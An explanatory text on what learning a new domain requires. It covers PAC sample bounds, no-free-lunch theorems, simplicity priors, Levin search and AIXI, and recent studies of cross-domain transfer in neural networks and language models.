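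When Blüml and colleagues changed the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, people's scores fell, but by less than any program's. The researchers suggest that the players may have scored lower because they were tired or had learned a safe route that did not exist in the new maze. The players had 15 minutes to get used to the new maze, while the programs' weights stayed fixed, so some of the human advantage may have come from learning during the test.

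## Why learning a new domain takes assumptions and data

A system that is not given the rules of a new domain has to learn them from experience. Fast calculation is not enough for this, because a limited set of observations usually fits many different rules, and further calculation on the same observations does not show which of them is right.

A learner might face a box with ten switches and a lamp. Each switch is either up or down, and hidden wiring determines which combinations light the lamp. The learner sees whether the lamp lights for some combinations and has to predict whether it lights for the others.

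Ten switches have 2^10 = 1,024 settings. A rule for the lamp must give a yes or no for every setting, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. After the learner has seen *k* different settings, 2^(1024−k) rules still fit. Even after 1,000 settings, 2^24 rules remain, or about 17 million.

For any setting the learner hasn't seen, the lamp lights under exactly half of the remaining rules. This is because the rules come in pairs that differ only on that setting, and if one rule in a pair fits the observations, so does the other. A computer could go through all 17 million in a moment, but it would find that the lamp lights under about 8.4 million of them and stays off under the other 8.4 million.

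### What an assumption is worth

Now suppose someone tells the learner that the rule is a *conjunction*, meaning that the lamp lights only when certain switches are in certain positions (for example, switch 2 up and switch 7 down) and the other switches make no difference. *PAC Learning* (Vempala, 2023) counts three options per feature. Here, each switch has to be up, has to be down, or doesn't matter, so ten switches allow 3^10 = 59,049 conjunctions.

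Finding a conjunction that fits takes so little calculation that a person could do it with pencil and paper. The learner starts with the first setting that lights the lamp and assumes that every switch must stay in that position. If the lamp later lights with one of those switches in the other position, the learner drops that switch from the conjunction.

The learner also needs enough examples. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, give a number that is sufficient:

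m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

Here *m* is the number of random examples, |H| is the number of candidate rules and ln is the natural logarithm. The learner chooses ε, the largest acceptable share of wrong predictions, and δ, the acceptable risk of learning a rule that is wrong more often than that. For conjunctions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives (10.99 + 3.00) ÷ 0.1, or about 140 examples.

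The reasoning behind the formula has three steps:

1. A rule that is wrong more than 10% of the time has less than a 90% chance of fitting one random example.
2. Its chance of fitting 140 independent examples is therefore below 0.9^140, or about 4 in 10 million.
3. At most 59,049 conjunctions are that bad, so the chance that any of them fits all 140 examples is below about 2%. This is within the 5% the learner accepted. (The formula rounds in the cautious direction.)

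| What the learner knows about the rule | Candidate rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp depends on a single switch | 20 | about 60 |
| Certain switches have to be up | 1,024 | about 100 |
| It is a conjunction | 59,049 | about 140 |
| Nothing | 2^1024 | about 7,130 |

If every setting is equally likely, a learner who draws 7,130 random examples will have seen all but about one of the 1,024 settings. The formula somewhat overstates how many examples are needed, but a learner who knows nothing about the rule can only guess at the settings it hasn't seen. Half of those guesses will be wrong on average, so the learner would have to see about 80% of the settings to bring its average error down to 10%.

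The guarantee holds even if the real rule isn't a conjunction. If some conjunction fits 140 random examples, it is probably close to right whatever the wiring is, and if the wiring follows a very different kind of rule, probably no conjunction will fit. But the settings that the learner later has to predict must come from the same source as the examples. If switches 2 and 7 always moved together in the examples, the learner couldn't tell which one mattered, much as the Pong programs could score points by tracking the wrong paddle.

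A faster computer can try more rules, but trying more rules can mislead a learner who has too little data. In the lecture the notes cover, Schapire tossed a coin to choose a yes-or-no label for each of a series of numbers, then asked students to guess the labels. The student who did best on the first ten got only two wrong, but got four of the next ten wrong. A computer that tried 1,024 random rules would on average find one that matched the first ten labels, but that rule would do no better than chance on the next ten.

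### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* extend the argument about the box to every method of learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. After someone has tasted six kinds, four possibilities remain for the other two: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever the person predicts for these two kinds, both predictions are right in one of the four cases, one is right in two cases, and neither is right in the remaining case.

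The computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the general result in the 1990s. If a training sample leaves out at least one case from a finite set of yes-or-no cases, and every possible rule counts equally, every learning algorithm has an average error of exactly 1/2 on the cases left out. That includes algorithms that toss a coin or predict the opposite of whatever has happened so far.

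A standard textbook version, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald also discuss, does not use the average. For any learning algorithm that sees at most half as many examples as there are possible cases, there is some situation in which its expected error over all cases is at least 1/4, even though another algorithm would make no errors there. So every algorithm that learns about the box from 512 examples or fewer does badly with some wiring that another algorithm would predict perfectly.

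Running time does not appear in either theorem. The proofs treat an algorithm as a function from data to predictions, so an infinitely fast computer has the same average performance as a slow one.

A similar theorem applies to search. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) considers programs that look for the lowest value of an unknown function by testing one point after another. Averaged over all possible functions, a program that always heads downhill does no better than one that always heads uphill, provided that neither tests the same point twice. Wolpert also considers *cross-validation*, in which a researcher keeps back part of the data, tests several learning methods on it and picks the best. Averaged over all possible rules, picking the method that did worst would work equally well.

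Wolpert gives all possible problems equal weight as a mathematical tool. He does not claim that this weighting describes the world, or recommend that scientists pick the worst method. He argues that an algorithm performs well only if it matches the problems it is used on. Knowing that real problems are not random is not enough to establish that match, because their structure might suit a different algorithm.

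Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to giving every rule the same weight. This amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones, so it is unsurprising that all learners then do equally badly. Wolpert asks the users of an algorithm to justify their belief that the world suits it, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he should justify the equal weights. They accept the weaker conclusion that no algorithm can learn from data alone in every situation where learning is possible. They add that most standard methods are designed to use both data and a set of candidate rules supplied by a researcher. The guarantees for these methods compare the result with the best rule in that set.

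### Betting on simple rules

Instead of considering only conjunctions, a learner can treat simple rules as more likely than complicated ones and let the data override this preference. A *prior* is an assumption, made before seeing any data from the new task, that some hypotheses are more likely than others.

One measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. For a typical lamp rule, that program is about 1,024 bits long, because it can't be much shorter than a list of the answers for all 1,024 settings. At most one rule in about eight million has a program of 1,000 bits or fewer. A conjunction needs only about 16 bits in a language designed for conjunctions.

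Suppose the learner halves a rule's starting weight for every extra bit in its description. The formula for the number of examples still works, with ln(1/weight) in place of ln |H|. At 10% error, each extra bit then adds about seven examples, so the learner can still learn a 100-bit rule but needs about 720 examples to do it.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this preference suits the real world, because real data are far simpler than random data, and that neural networks already have it. To test whether it carries over between domains, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel per column. They trained networks designed for photographs on these images. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the networks' built-in assumptions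 about pictures did not help, but the networks still predicted well on new rows. The researchers could explain most of this success by how much the trained networks could be compressed.

They also gave GPT-3 number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and this bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. GPT-3 may have learned some of the bias from its training text, but some of it comes from the network's design, because GPT-2, an earlier language model, also tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences before training, when its weights were still random.

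These results explain why one kind of network can learn so many subjects, but they do not refute the theorems. Wolpert had already answered earlier versions of the argument from simplicity by pointing out that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems will come up. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise rejects basing a definition of intelligence on simplicity. The datasets in these experiments are also an unusually learnable selection, because people collected them hoping to predict something from them.

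Simplicity isn't enough in practice either. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers such as GPT-3 do a fixed amount of calculation for each input. Some short programs need more calculation than that, so these networks can't run them.

### Trying every program

If short programs are a good bet, a fast enough computer could simply try them all. The mathematician Leonid Levin published an efficient way to do this in 1973. *Levin search* applies to problems where a correct answer is easy to recognise, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out the procedure:

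1. Start with a small budget of computing steps.
2. Run all programs up to a certain length, and halve a program's share of the budget for every extra bit in its length.
3. Check each answer, and stop if one is correct.
4. If none is, double the budget and begin again.

If a program of *l* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, including the check, Levin search finishes within 2^(l+1) × *t* steps. The multiplier depends on the length of the program and not on the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the fastest possible program, apart from a constant factor.

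But that constant can be enormous. The figures below are for a solution that needs a single step, and they leave out the final doubling. A solution that needs a million steps would take a million times as long to find.

| Length of the solution | Steps in the search | Time at 10^18 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 10^12 | about a microsecond |
| 60 bits | about 10^18 | about a second |
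| 80 bits | about 10^24 | about two weeks |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | about 40,000 years |

As in chess, a thousandfold speed-up extends the search only a little, to programs about ten bits longer. In the box, by contrast, a learner needs only about 70 more examples for a rule that is ten bits longer.

A better language helps much more than a faster machine. Suppose a 100-bit solution consists of four standard procedures of 25 bits each. If the searcher has a library of 1,024 procedures that includes these four, it can refer to each by a 10-bit number. The same solution then takes 40 bits, and the search time drops from 40,000 years to a microsecond. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of this branch of mathematics, proposed something similar in 1985. According to Chedid, he argued that a machine could not match human problem-solving if it started from scratch each time, and should build new solutions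 from references to old ones.

Levin suspects that people already have an efficient language of this kind. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet can prove difficult theorems. He infers that people must have a built-in way of guessing that is quite general and efficient. He calls part of this argument just a feeling, and no one has proved how small the constant factor can be.

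In 2002 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reduced the multiplier to 5 for problems where a proof can establish that a program is correct and how long it will take. His method uses 10% of its time to search for such proofs, 10% to compare the running times they guarantee, and 80% to run the best program found so far. However, it also needs a fixed start-up time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the formula still contains an enormous number, but it is added instead of multiplied.

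Levin search cannot solve the box problem, because it needs a way to check the answer. It could find a short program that matches the lamp in all the settings the learner has seen, but only further observations can show whether the program is right about the other settings.

### What unlimited computation would buy

Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict under this kind of uncertainty. The method starts with every program that could be generating the observations and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It discards programs that the observations contradict, then predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights. In the box, this method would consider conjunctions along with every other rule.

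Hutter's *AIXI* extends the idea to an agent that can act. It considers every environment that a program could describe, weights them in the same way, and calculates the reward it could expect from each course of action. It then takes the first step of the best plan, observes the result and repeats the process. No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of everything it might be given.

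Even with unlimited computation, Solomonoff's method has to learn from its mistakes. Hutter proved that when a sequence follows a fixed computable rule, the number of wrong predictions has an upper limit proportional to the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. This limit is low for a simple rule but above zero.

The same ideas led to a mathematical definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

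Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

In this formula, π is the agent and μ is an environment that a program can describe. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The sum covers all such environments. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

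AIXI scores the highest possible by this measure. Deep Blue scores very low because it collects rewards only in chess, a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. This program would play terrible chess, but it can make some progress in many simple environments.

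The formula for universal intelligence does not include calculation speed, so two agents that choose the same actions get the same score even if one takes a million times longer. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

Legg and Hutter defend their preference for simple environments with a typical intelligence-test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 next. Both answers are consistent with the four numbers, and people choose 10 because its rule is simpler.

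But which rule is simpler depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with a one-word name for the long formula, 58 would be the simple answer. This has only a limited effect on pure prediction, because a program of fixed length can translate one general-purpose programming language into another, so the lengths of descriptions in the two languages differ by a limited amount.

Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an agent that chooses its own actions has no such protection. They designed a language that gives a large weight to one environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine but gives zero reward forever after any departure from it. With this language, AIXI keeps to the routine as long as it expects even a small reward from it. It never discovers its mistake, because it would have to break the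 routine to find out. A person convinced that all unfamiliar foods are deadly is in a similar position.

Depending on the language chosen, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter accept that the languages that produce these results are unnatural. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that scores depend on the language, but expected the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which languages count as natural for this purpose. So even an infinitely fast agent relies on an assumption its designers must choose.

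### Correct answers without learning

A system can also give sensible answers without learning anything. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, although it only looks things up. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

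Such a table is easy to make for the box with ten switches. It needs 1,024 yes-or-no entries and gives the right answer almost instantly. But if someone changes the wiring, the table will still give the old answers. The method also becomes impossible as the number of switches grows. A box with 300 switches would need about 2 × 10^90 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

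In one of their proofs, Leike and Hutter use a lookup table that lists what AIXI would do after every possible series of events, up to some number of steps. The table can score almost as highly as AIXI because their version of the intelligence measure gives very little weight to rewards in the distant future. The measure depends only on rewards, so it can't distinguish an agent that works out what to do from one that follows a list. Chollet's measure, by contrast, takes into account how much prior knowledge and practice a system needed to acquire its skills.

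Somebody has to fill in the table, so it does not show that intelligent behaviour is possible without any intelligence. Filling it in means observing all 1,024 settings for the small box, and would mean working out AIXI's choices in advance for the AIXI table.

### How much can a falling apple reveal?

Some writers think that a fast enough reasoner would need very little data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which flickering stars send humanity a message at one bit per second. The average IQ in this world is 140, and almost everyone clever enough works on the message. From about 4 million bits, which take a month and a half to arrive, people develop a theory that the message shows objects in another universe with five dimensions. The senders live so slowly that three of their days last half a billion years for humanity,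 which has plenty of time to outwit them. Humanity in the story represents a very fast AI, and the senders represent people.

Yudkowsky concludes that people use only a tiny fraction of the information in what they see. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and be seriously considering it by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. But he accepts that one bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability.

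By this limit, a webcam seems to provide more than enough data. If a program for general relativity fits into a kilobyte, it is at most about 8,000 bits long. A single uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million.

But most of those bits may be irrelevant or repeat each other. A learner who tries the same setting of the box 1,000 times gets 1,000 answers but learns no more than from the first. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, gives the example of an expensive camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which records far more pixels than a cheap camera but hardly any more information.

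titotal's main objection is that many theories fit the same footage. The apple might be falling because the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or because the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than the apple. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, that is not the simplest theory. A preference for simplicity could therefore lead the superintelligence away from the right answer.

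The relevant effects are also far too small for a webcam to detect. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of less than 3 trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on each apple with billions of times that force. The physicist Henry Cavendish needed heavy metal balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure this kind of attraction in a laboratory. Astronomers tested general relativity by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse and measuring how much the Sun's gravity bent their light.

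titotal illustrates the argument with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures. Real footage might well contain more clues than these two images, but the reasoner would have to know that it was real.

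The two writers disagree partly about what counts as coming up with a theory. Yudkowsky says only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity, which is plausible, since mathematicians had already invented the geometry Einstein used. titotal asks whether the superintelligence would have good reason to believe the theory. A learner can list all 59,049 conjunctions before looking at the box, but even if the right one is among them, listing it does not help predict the lamp.

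Yudkowsky's story itself shows how much new data can matter. After ten years of work on the first picture, scientists still have two leading theories. The first 128 bits of a second picture, which arrive in about two minutes, rule out one of them. Later, people learn much more about the aliens' universe by reading their physics papers, and then get laboratories there to make things for them.

An intelligent reasoner can also learn more from each observation by choosing what to observe. Once the learner has found one setting that lights the lamp, 1,024 conjunctions still fit. The learner can then flip one switch at a time, returning each to its original position before trying the next. If the lamp goes out, that switch matters; otherwise it doesn't. Each test eliminates half of the remaining conjunctions, the most that Yudkowsky's limit allows on average, so ten tests identify the rule exactly.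 A learner who can only watch random settings might need more than a hundred examples to find a rule that is approximately right. But if a switch is glued in place, no calculation can determine whether it matters.

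## Transfer between domains in neural networks

A learner can also get its assumptions from earlier learning. Someone who has worked out twenty boxes of switches, all wired as conjunctions, will try conjunctions first on the next box and will probably need fewer examples. *Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on performance or learning speed in another. It is *positive* if the earlier learning helps and *negative* if it hinders, as it might if the next box followed a different kind of rule. *Near* transfer is between similar tasks, such as writing programs in two related languages. *Far* transfer is between tasks with little in common on the surface, such as solving equations and giving travel advice.

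### How earlier training helps or hurts

In a neural network, transfer happens because both domains use the same weights:

1. Training on the first domain adjusts the weights until the network calculates intermediate quantities, called *features*, that improve its predictions. A network trained on English text might, for example, learn to track whether a bracket is still open.
2. When the network first receives computer code, the same weights process it. Tracking brackets is useful there too, so the network doesn't have to learn it again.
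3. Further training on code adjusts the weights again. This can strengthen features that help with code and overwrite features that only English needed.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, give a formula for the effect of one training step. A *gradient* lists how quickly the network's error on a domain rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small distance the other way. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two domains, a step that trains the first domain has this effect on the second:

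change in error on the second domain ≈ −η × (g₁ · g₂)

η is the size of the step, and the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the results. Suppose a network has only two weights and g₁ is (3, 1). If g₂ is (2, 1), the product is 7, so training on the first domain also lowers the error on the second. If g₂ is (−2, 1), the product is −5 and the error on the second domain rises. If g₂ is (1, −3), the product is zero and that error hardly changes.

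The researchers used this idea to choose training domains for small language models. Their program favoured domains whose gradients pointed in similar directions to the other domains' gradients. Average scores across six domains were up to 2.8 percentage points higher than with a program that only considered where the model was currently improving. But the formula is accurate only for small steps, so researchers can't predict the result of a long training run from a single comparison of gradients.

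### Measuring transfer in examples

The most direct way to measure transfer is to compare how many examples a network needs to reach a fixed score with and without earlier training. Suppose a network that starts from random weights needs 10,000 labelled X-rays to detect fractures with 90% accuracy, while a copy first trained on ordinary photographs needs 2,500. Training on photographs reduced the number of X-rays needed by three-quarters. If the copy had needed 12,000, the transfer would have been negative.

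This measure leaves out the photographs, of which there may be millions. Leaving them out is reasonable if X-rays are scarce and the photo-trained network already exists. But the network may still have been trained on far more images than a medical student has seen.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, made an early attempt to predict such savings. They trained transformers on English text, then *fine-tuned* them, or trained them further, on code in the programming language Python. They compared these networks with others of the same size that had seen only Python. The *effective data transferred*, D_T, is the amount of extra Python that a Python-only network would need to do equally well:

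D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights. For English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters of effective data, nearly 500 times the Python used for fine-tuning. The researchers' direct comparison for this case gave about 1,000 times, so the formula is only a rough guide. If half the earlier training data is code in other programming languages, the formula gives almost four times as much effective data, as one would expect when the two domains are more alike.

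Ten times as much Python multiplies D_T by only about 1.5, so earlier training matters most when data from the new domain are scarce. Networks with a million weights trained on more than 100 million characters of Python even did worse if they had started with English. Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification*, because the earlier training seemed to make the weights hard to change. They did not investigate whether better training settings would solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later took a simpler approach, predicting a network's error directly from the amounts of earlier training and fine-tuning data.

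### One network for 604 tasks

Gato, a single network for games, robotics and language, was an early test of whether training on many domains produces transfer between them. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes how it learned from recordings of specialist programs, along with text and images. On more than 450 of 604 simulated control tasks, it scored at least halfway between random play and the specialist.

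Broad training did not reliably help the neural network Gato learn new tasks. "A Generalist Agent" tested this by keeping four tasks out of the training data, then fine-tuning a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the data worked best for pole balancing and a simulated assembly task, but earlier training on text and images alone did not help with the first and worsened performance on the second. For collecting apples in a 3D world, earlier training on similar tasks was enough to approach the maximum score. On Atari boxing, a network that started from random weights beat every version with earlier training, perhaps because the game looks so different from the other data.

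Gato did much better on a new version of a familiar task. In all its robot training, the task had been to stack a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. This was near transfer, since the robot arm, the cameras and many of the movements were the same. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on robots and simulated agents, concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared design.

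### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

Language models start with much broader knowledge than Gato had. Since 2025, several groups have studied whether extra training in mathematics improves the models' other abilities. The training usually takes one of two forms. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful solutions more likely.

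Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains to other domains. Gains from reinforcement learning transferred better than those from supervised fine-tuning. To compare the two methods directly, the researchers used each to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on the same mathematics problems.

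| Average score (%) | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Four other reasoning tests | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Four tests of conversation, instructions, facts and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage to the model's existing features than supervised training does. By their measure, it shifted the features less than half as far on mathematics questions. But on the tests in the bottom row, where the scores differ most, the shifts were almost equal (36.9 against 38.2), so something else must also contribute to the difference in scores.

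Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning can worsen performance outside the training domain too. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On eight of 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse, although in two of the eight at least one model's score changed by less than a point.

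| Test | Qwen, before and after (%) | Gemma, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

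One likely reason is that Gemma, unlike Qwen, had already been trained to follow instructions. Gemma also learned much less mathematics from the problems.

Cheng and colleagues' more general explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model favour strategies that worked in training. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts per question, and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On their account, performance in another domain improves if that domain requires the favoured strategies and worsens if it requires ones the model now rarely uses. Since two models begin with different preferences, the same training can help one and harm the other. This explanation fits the results, but it can't yet be used to predict which scores will rise.

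The two studies got different results from the same starting model and source of problems. Qwen's score on IFEval rose from 69.2% to 70.0% in Huan and colleagues' study but fell by almost seven points in Cheng and colleagues' study. The training runs must have differed considerably, because the first model reached 55.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest, and the second only 33.1%.

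Supervised training had more harmful side effects than reinforcement learning in both studies. In the later one, it lowered Gemma's score on all 14 outside tests. But Qwen scored 63.0% on AIME 2024 after supervised training, nearly twice its score after reinforcement learning, so supervised training can be the better choice for someone who only needs the trained skill.

### Which domains help each other

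In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems involved knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained between the first and last training steps.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
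|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves problems improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But performance in logic and puzzles improved mainly with training in the same domain. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier training had included a lot of mathematics but few puzzles of these kinds, so there was more mathematical ability to bring out. Gains could also be lost in later training. When a model trained on science was then trained on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%.

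In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same Qwen model on either mathematics or ordinary conversation. One copy practised on 5,000 mathematics problems, and an automatic checker marked its answers. Another responded to 5,000 chat prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and a *reward model*, a separate network trained on human preferences, scored its responses. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics.

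| Test | Before (%) | After mathematics (%) | After chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did. Mathematics training also greatly improved conversation, though much less than chat training did.

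Studies disagree about which domains are most useful to train on. In experiments by Yang, Liu and colleagues, training on tables raised scores on simulation problems by 14.6 points. Training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0 points and was among the least useful for improving performance in other domains. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found mathematics the most useful domain to train on and the hardest to improve by training on others. That study compared guaranteed minimum accuracies, which may not rank domains in the same order as actual scores.

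Games can also be useful training. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn with text characters. The model then solved 63.5% of a separate set of reasoning problems, more than versions trained on mathematics or code. The value of a training domain seems to depend on the model and the test, so a single ranking of domains is unlikely to hold for all of them.

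### Skill, knowledge or answer format?

After training in one domain, a model's score can rise in another for at least three reasons. The model may have acquired a reasoning skill that both domains need. The training may have brought out knowledge it already had. Or the model may have learned to present its answers in a form that the scoring program recognises.

Answer format explains a large part of some gains. Studies report very different starting scores for the same model.

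| Model and test | Study | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning on mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base, MATH500 | Huan and colleagues | 60.4 | 87.8 |
| | Cheng and colleagues | 75.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, ACPBench | Huan and colleagues | 10.7 | 65.4 |
| | Cheng and colleagues | 54.3 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH500 | Yang, Wang and colleagues | 40.6 | 66.3 |
| | Yin and colleagues | 71.6 | 79.8 |
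| Qwen3-4B-Base, GPQA | Yang, Wang and colleagues | 10.7 | 19.6 |
| | Yin and colleagues | 43.4 | 43.4 |

GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. A starting score of 10.7% suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the program could read. Yin and colleagues, who used a subset of GPQA, measured a starting score well above chance and found no gain from mathematics training.

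A low starting score can distort summaries of transfer. Huan and colleagues use an index that divides the average percentage gain outside mathematics by the average percentage gain in mathematics. Their model trained with reinforcement learning scores about 80% on this index for other reasoning tests. But one of those tests, ACPBench, accounts for about 87% of the gain outside mathematics, because its low starting score inflated its percentage gain.

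Better formatting can't explain all of the improvement, though. When Yin and colleagues sorted the untrained model's mistakes on MATH500, only 1.8% of its answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, while 26.6% had faulty reasoning. Mathematics training reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 19.6%, and chat training to 20.0%. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar check on a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on MATH500 rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that it already answered in the right format, its score rose from 83% to 88%. The five-point gain is probably the better measure of how much its reasoning improved.

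Existing knowledge matters too. When Yin and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from Meta, mathematics training raised its MATH500 score by only about three points, compared with eight for Qwen. The untrained Qwen model tested by Cheng and colleagues solved 15.7% of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt each, but 90% with 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved 33.5% with one attempt and 83% with 1,024. So training made correct answers more frequent without widening the range of contest problems the model could eventually solve. (AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so some of the successes over many attempts may be lucky guesses.)

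On a planning task called BoxNet, training raised the share of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Across the 240 questions, about one in eight of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts. These strategies may have been new to the model, or too rare before training to appear in 16 attempts.

The best evidence for a shared skill comes from programming. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on all six external programming benchmarks, even with two harnesses it had not used in training. The 20-point gain was an increase from one to five tasks solved out of 20.

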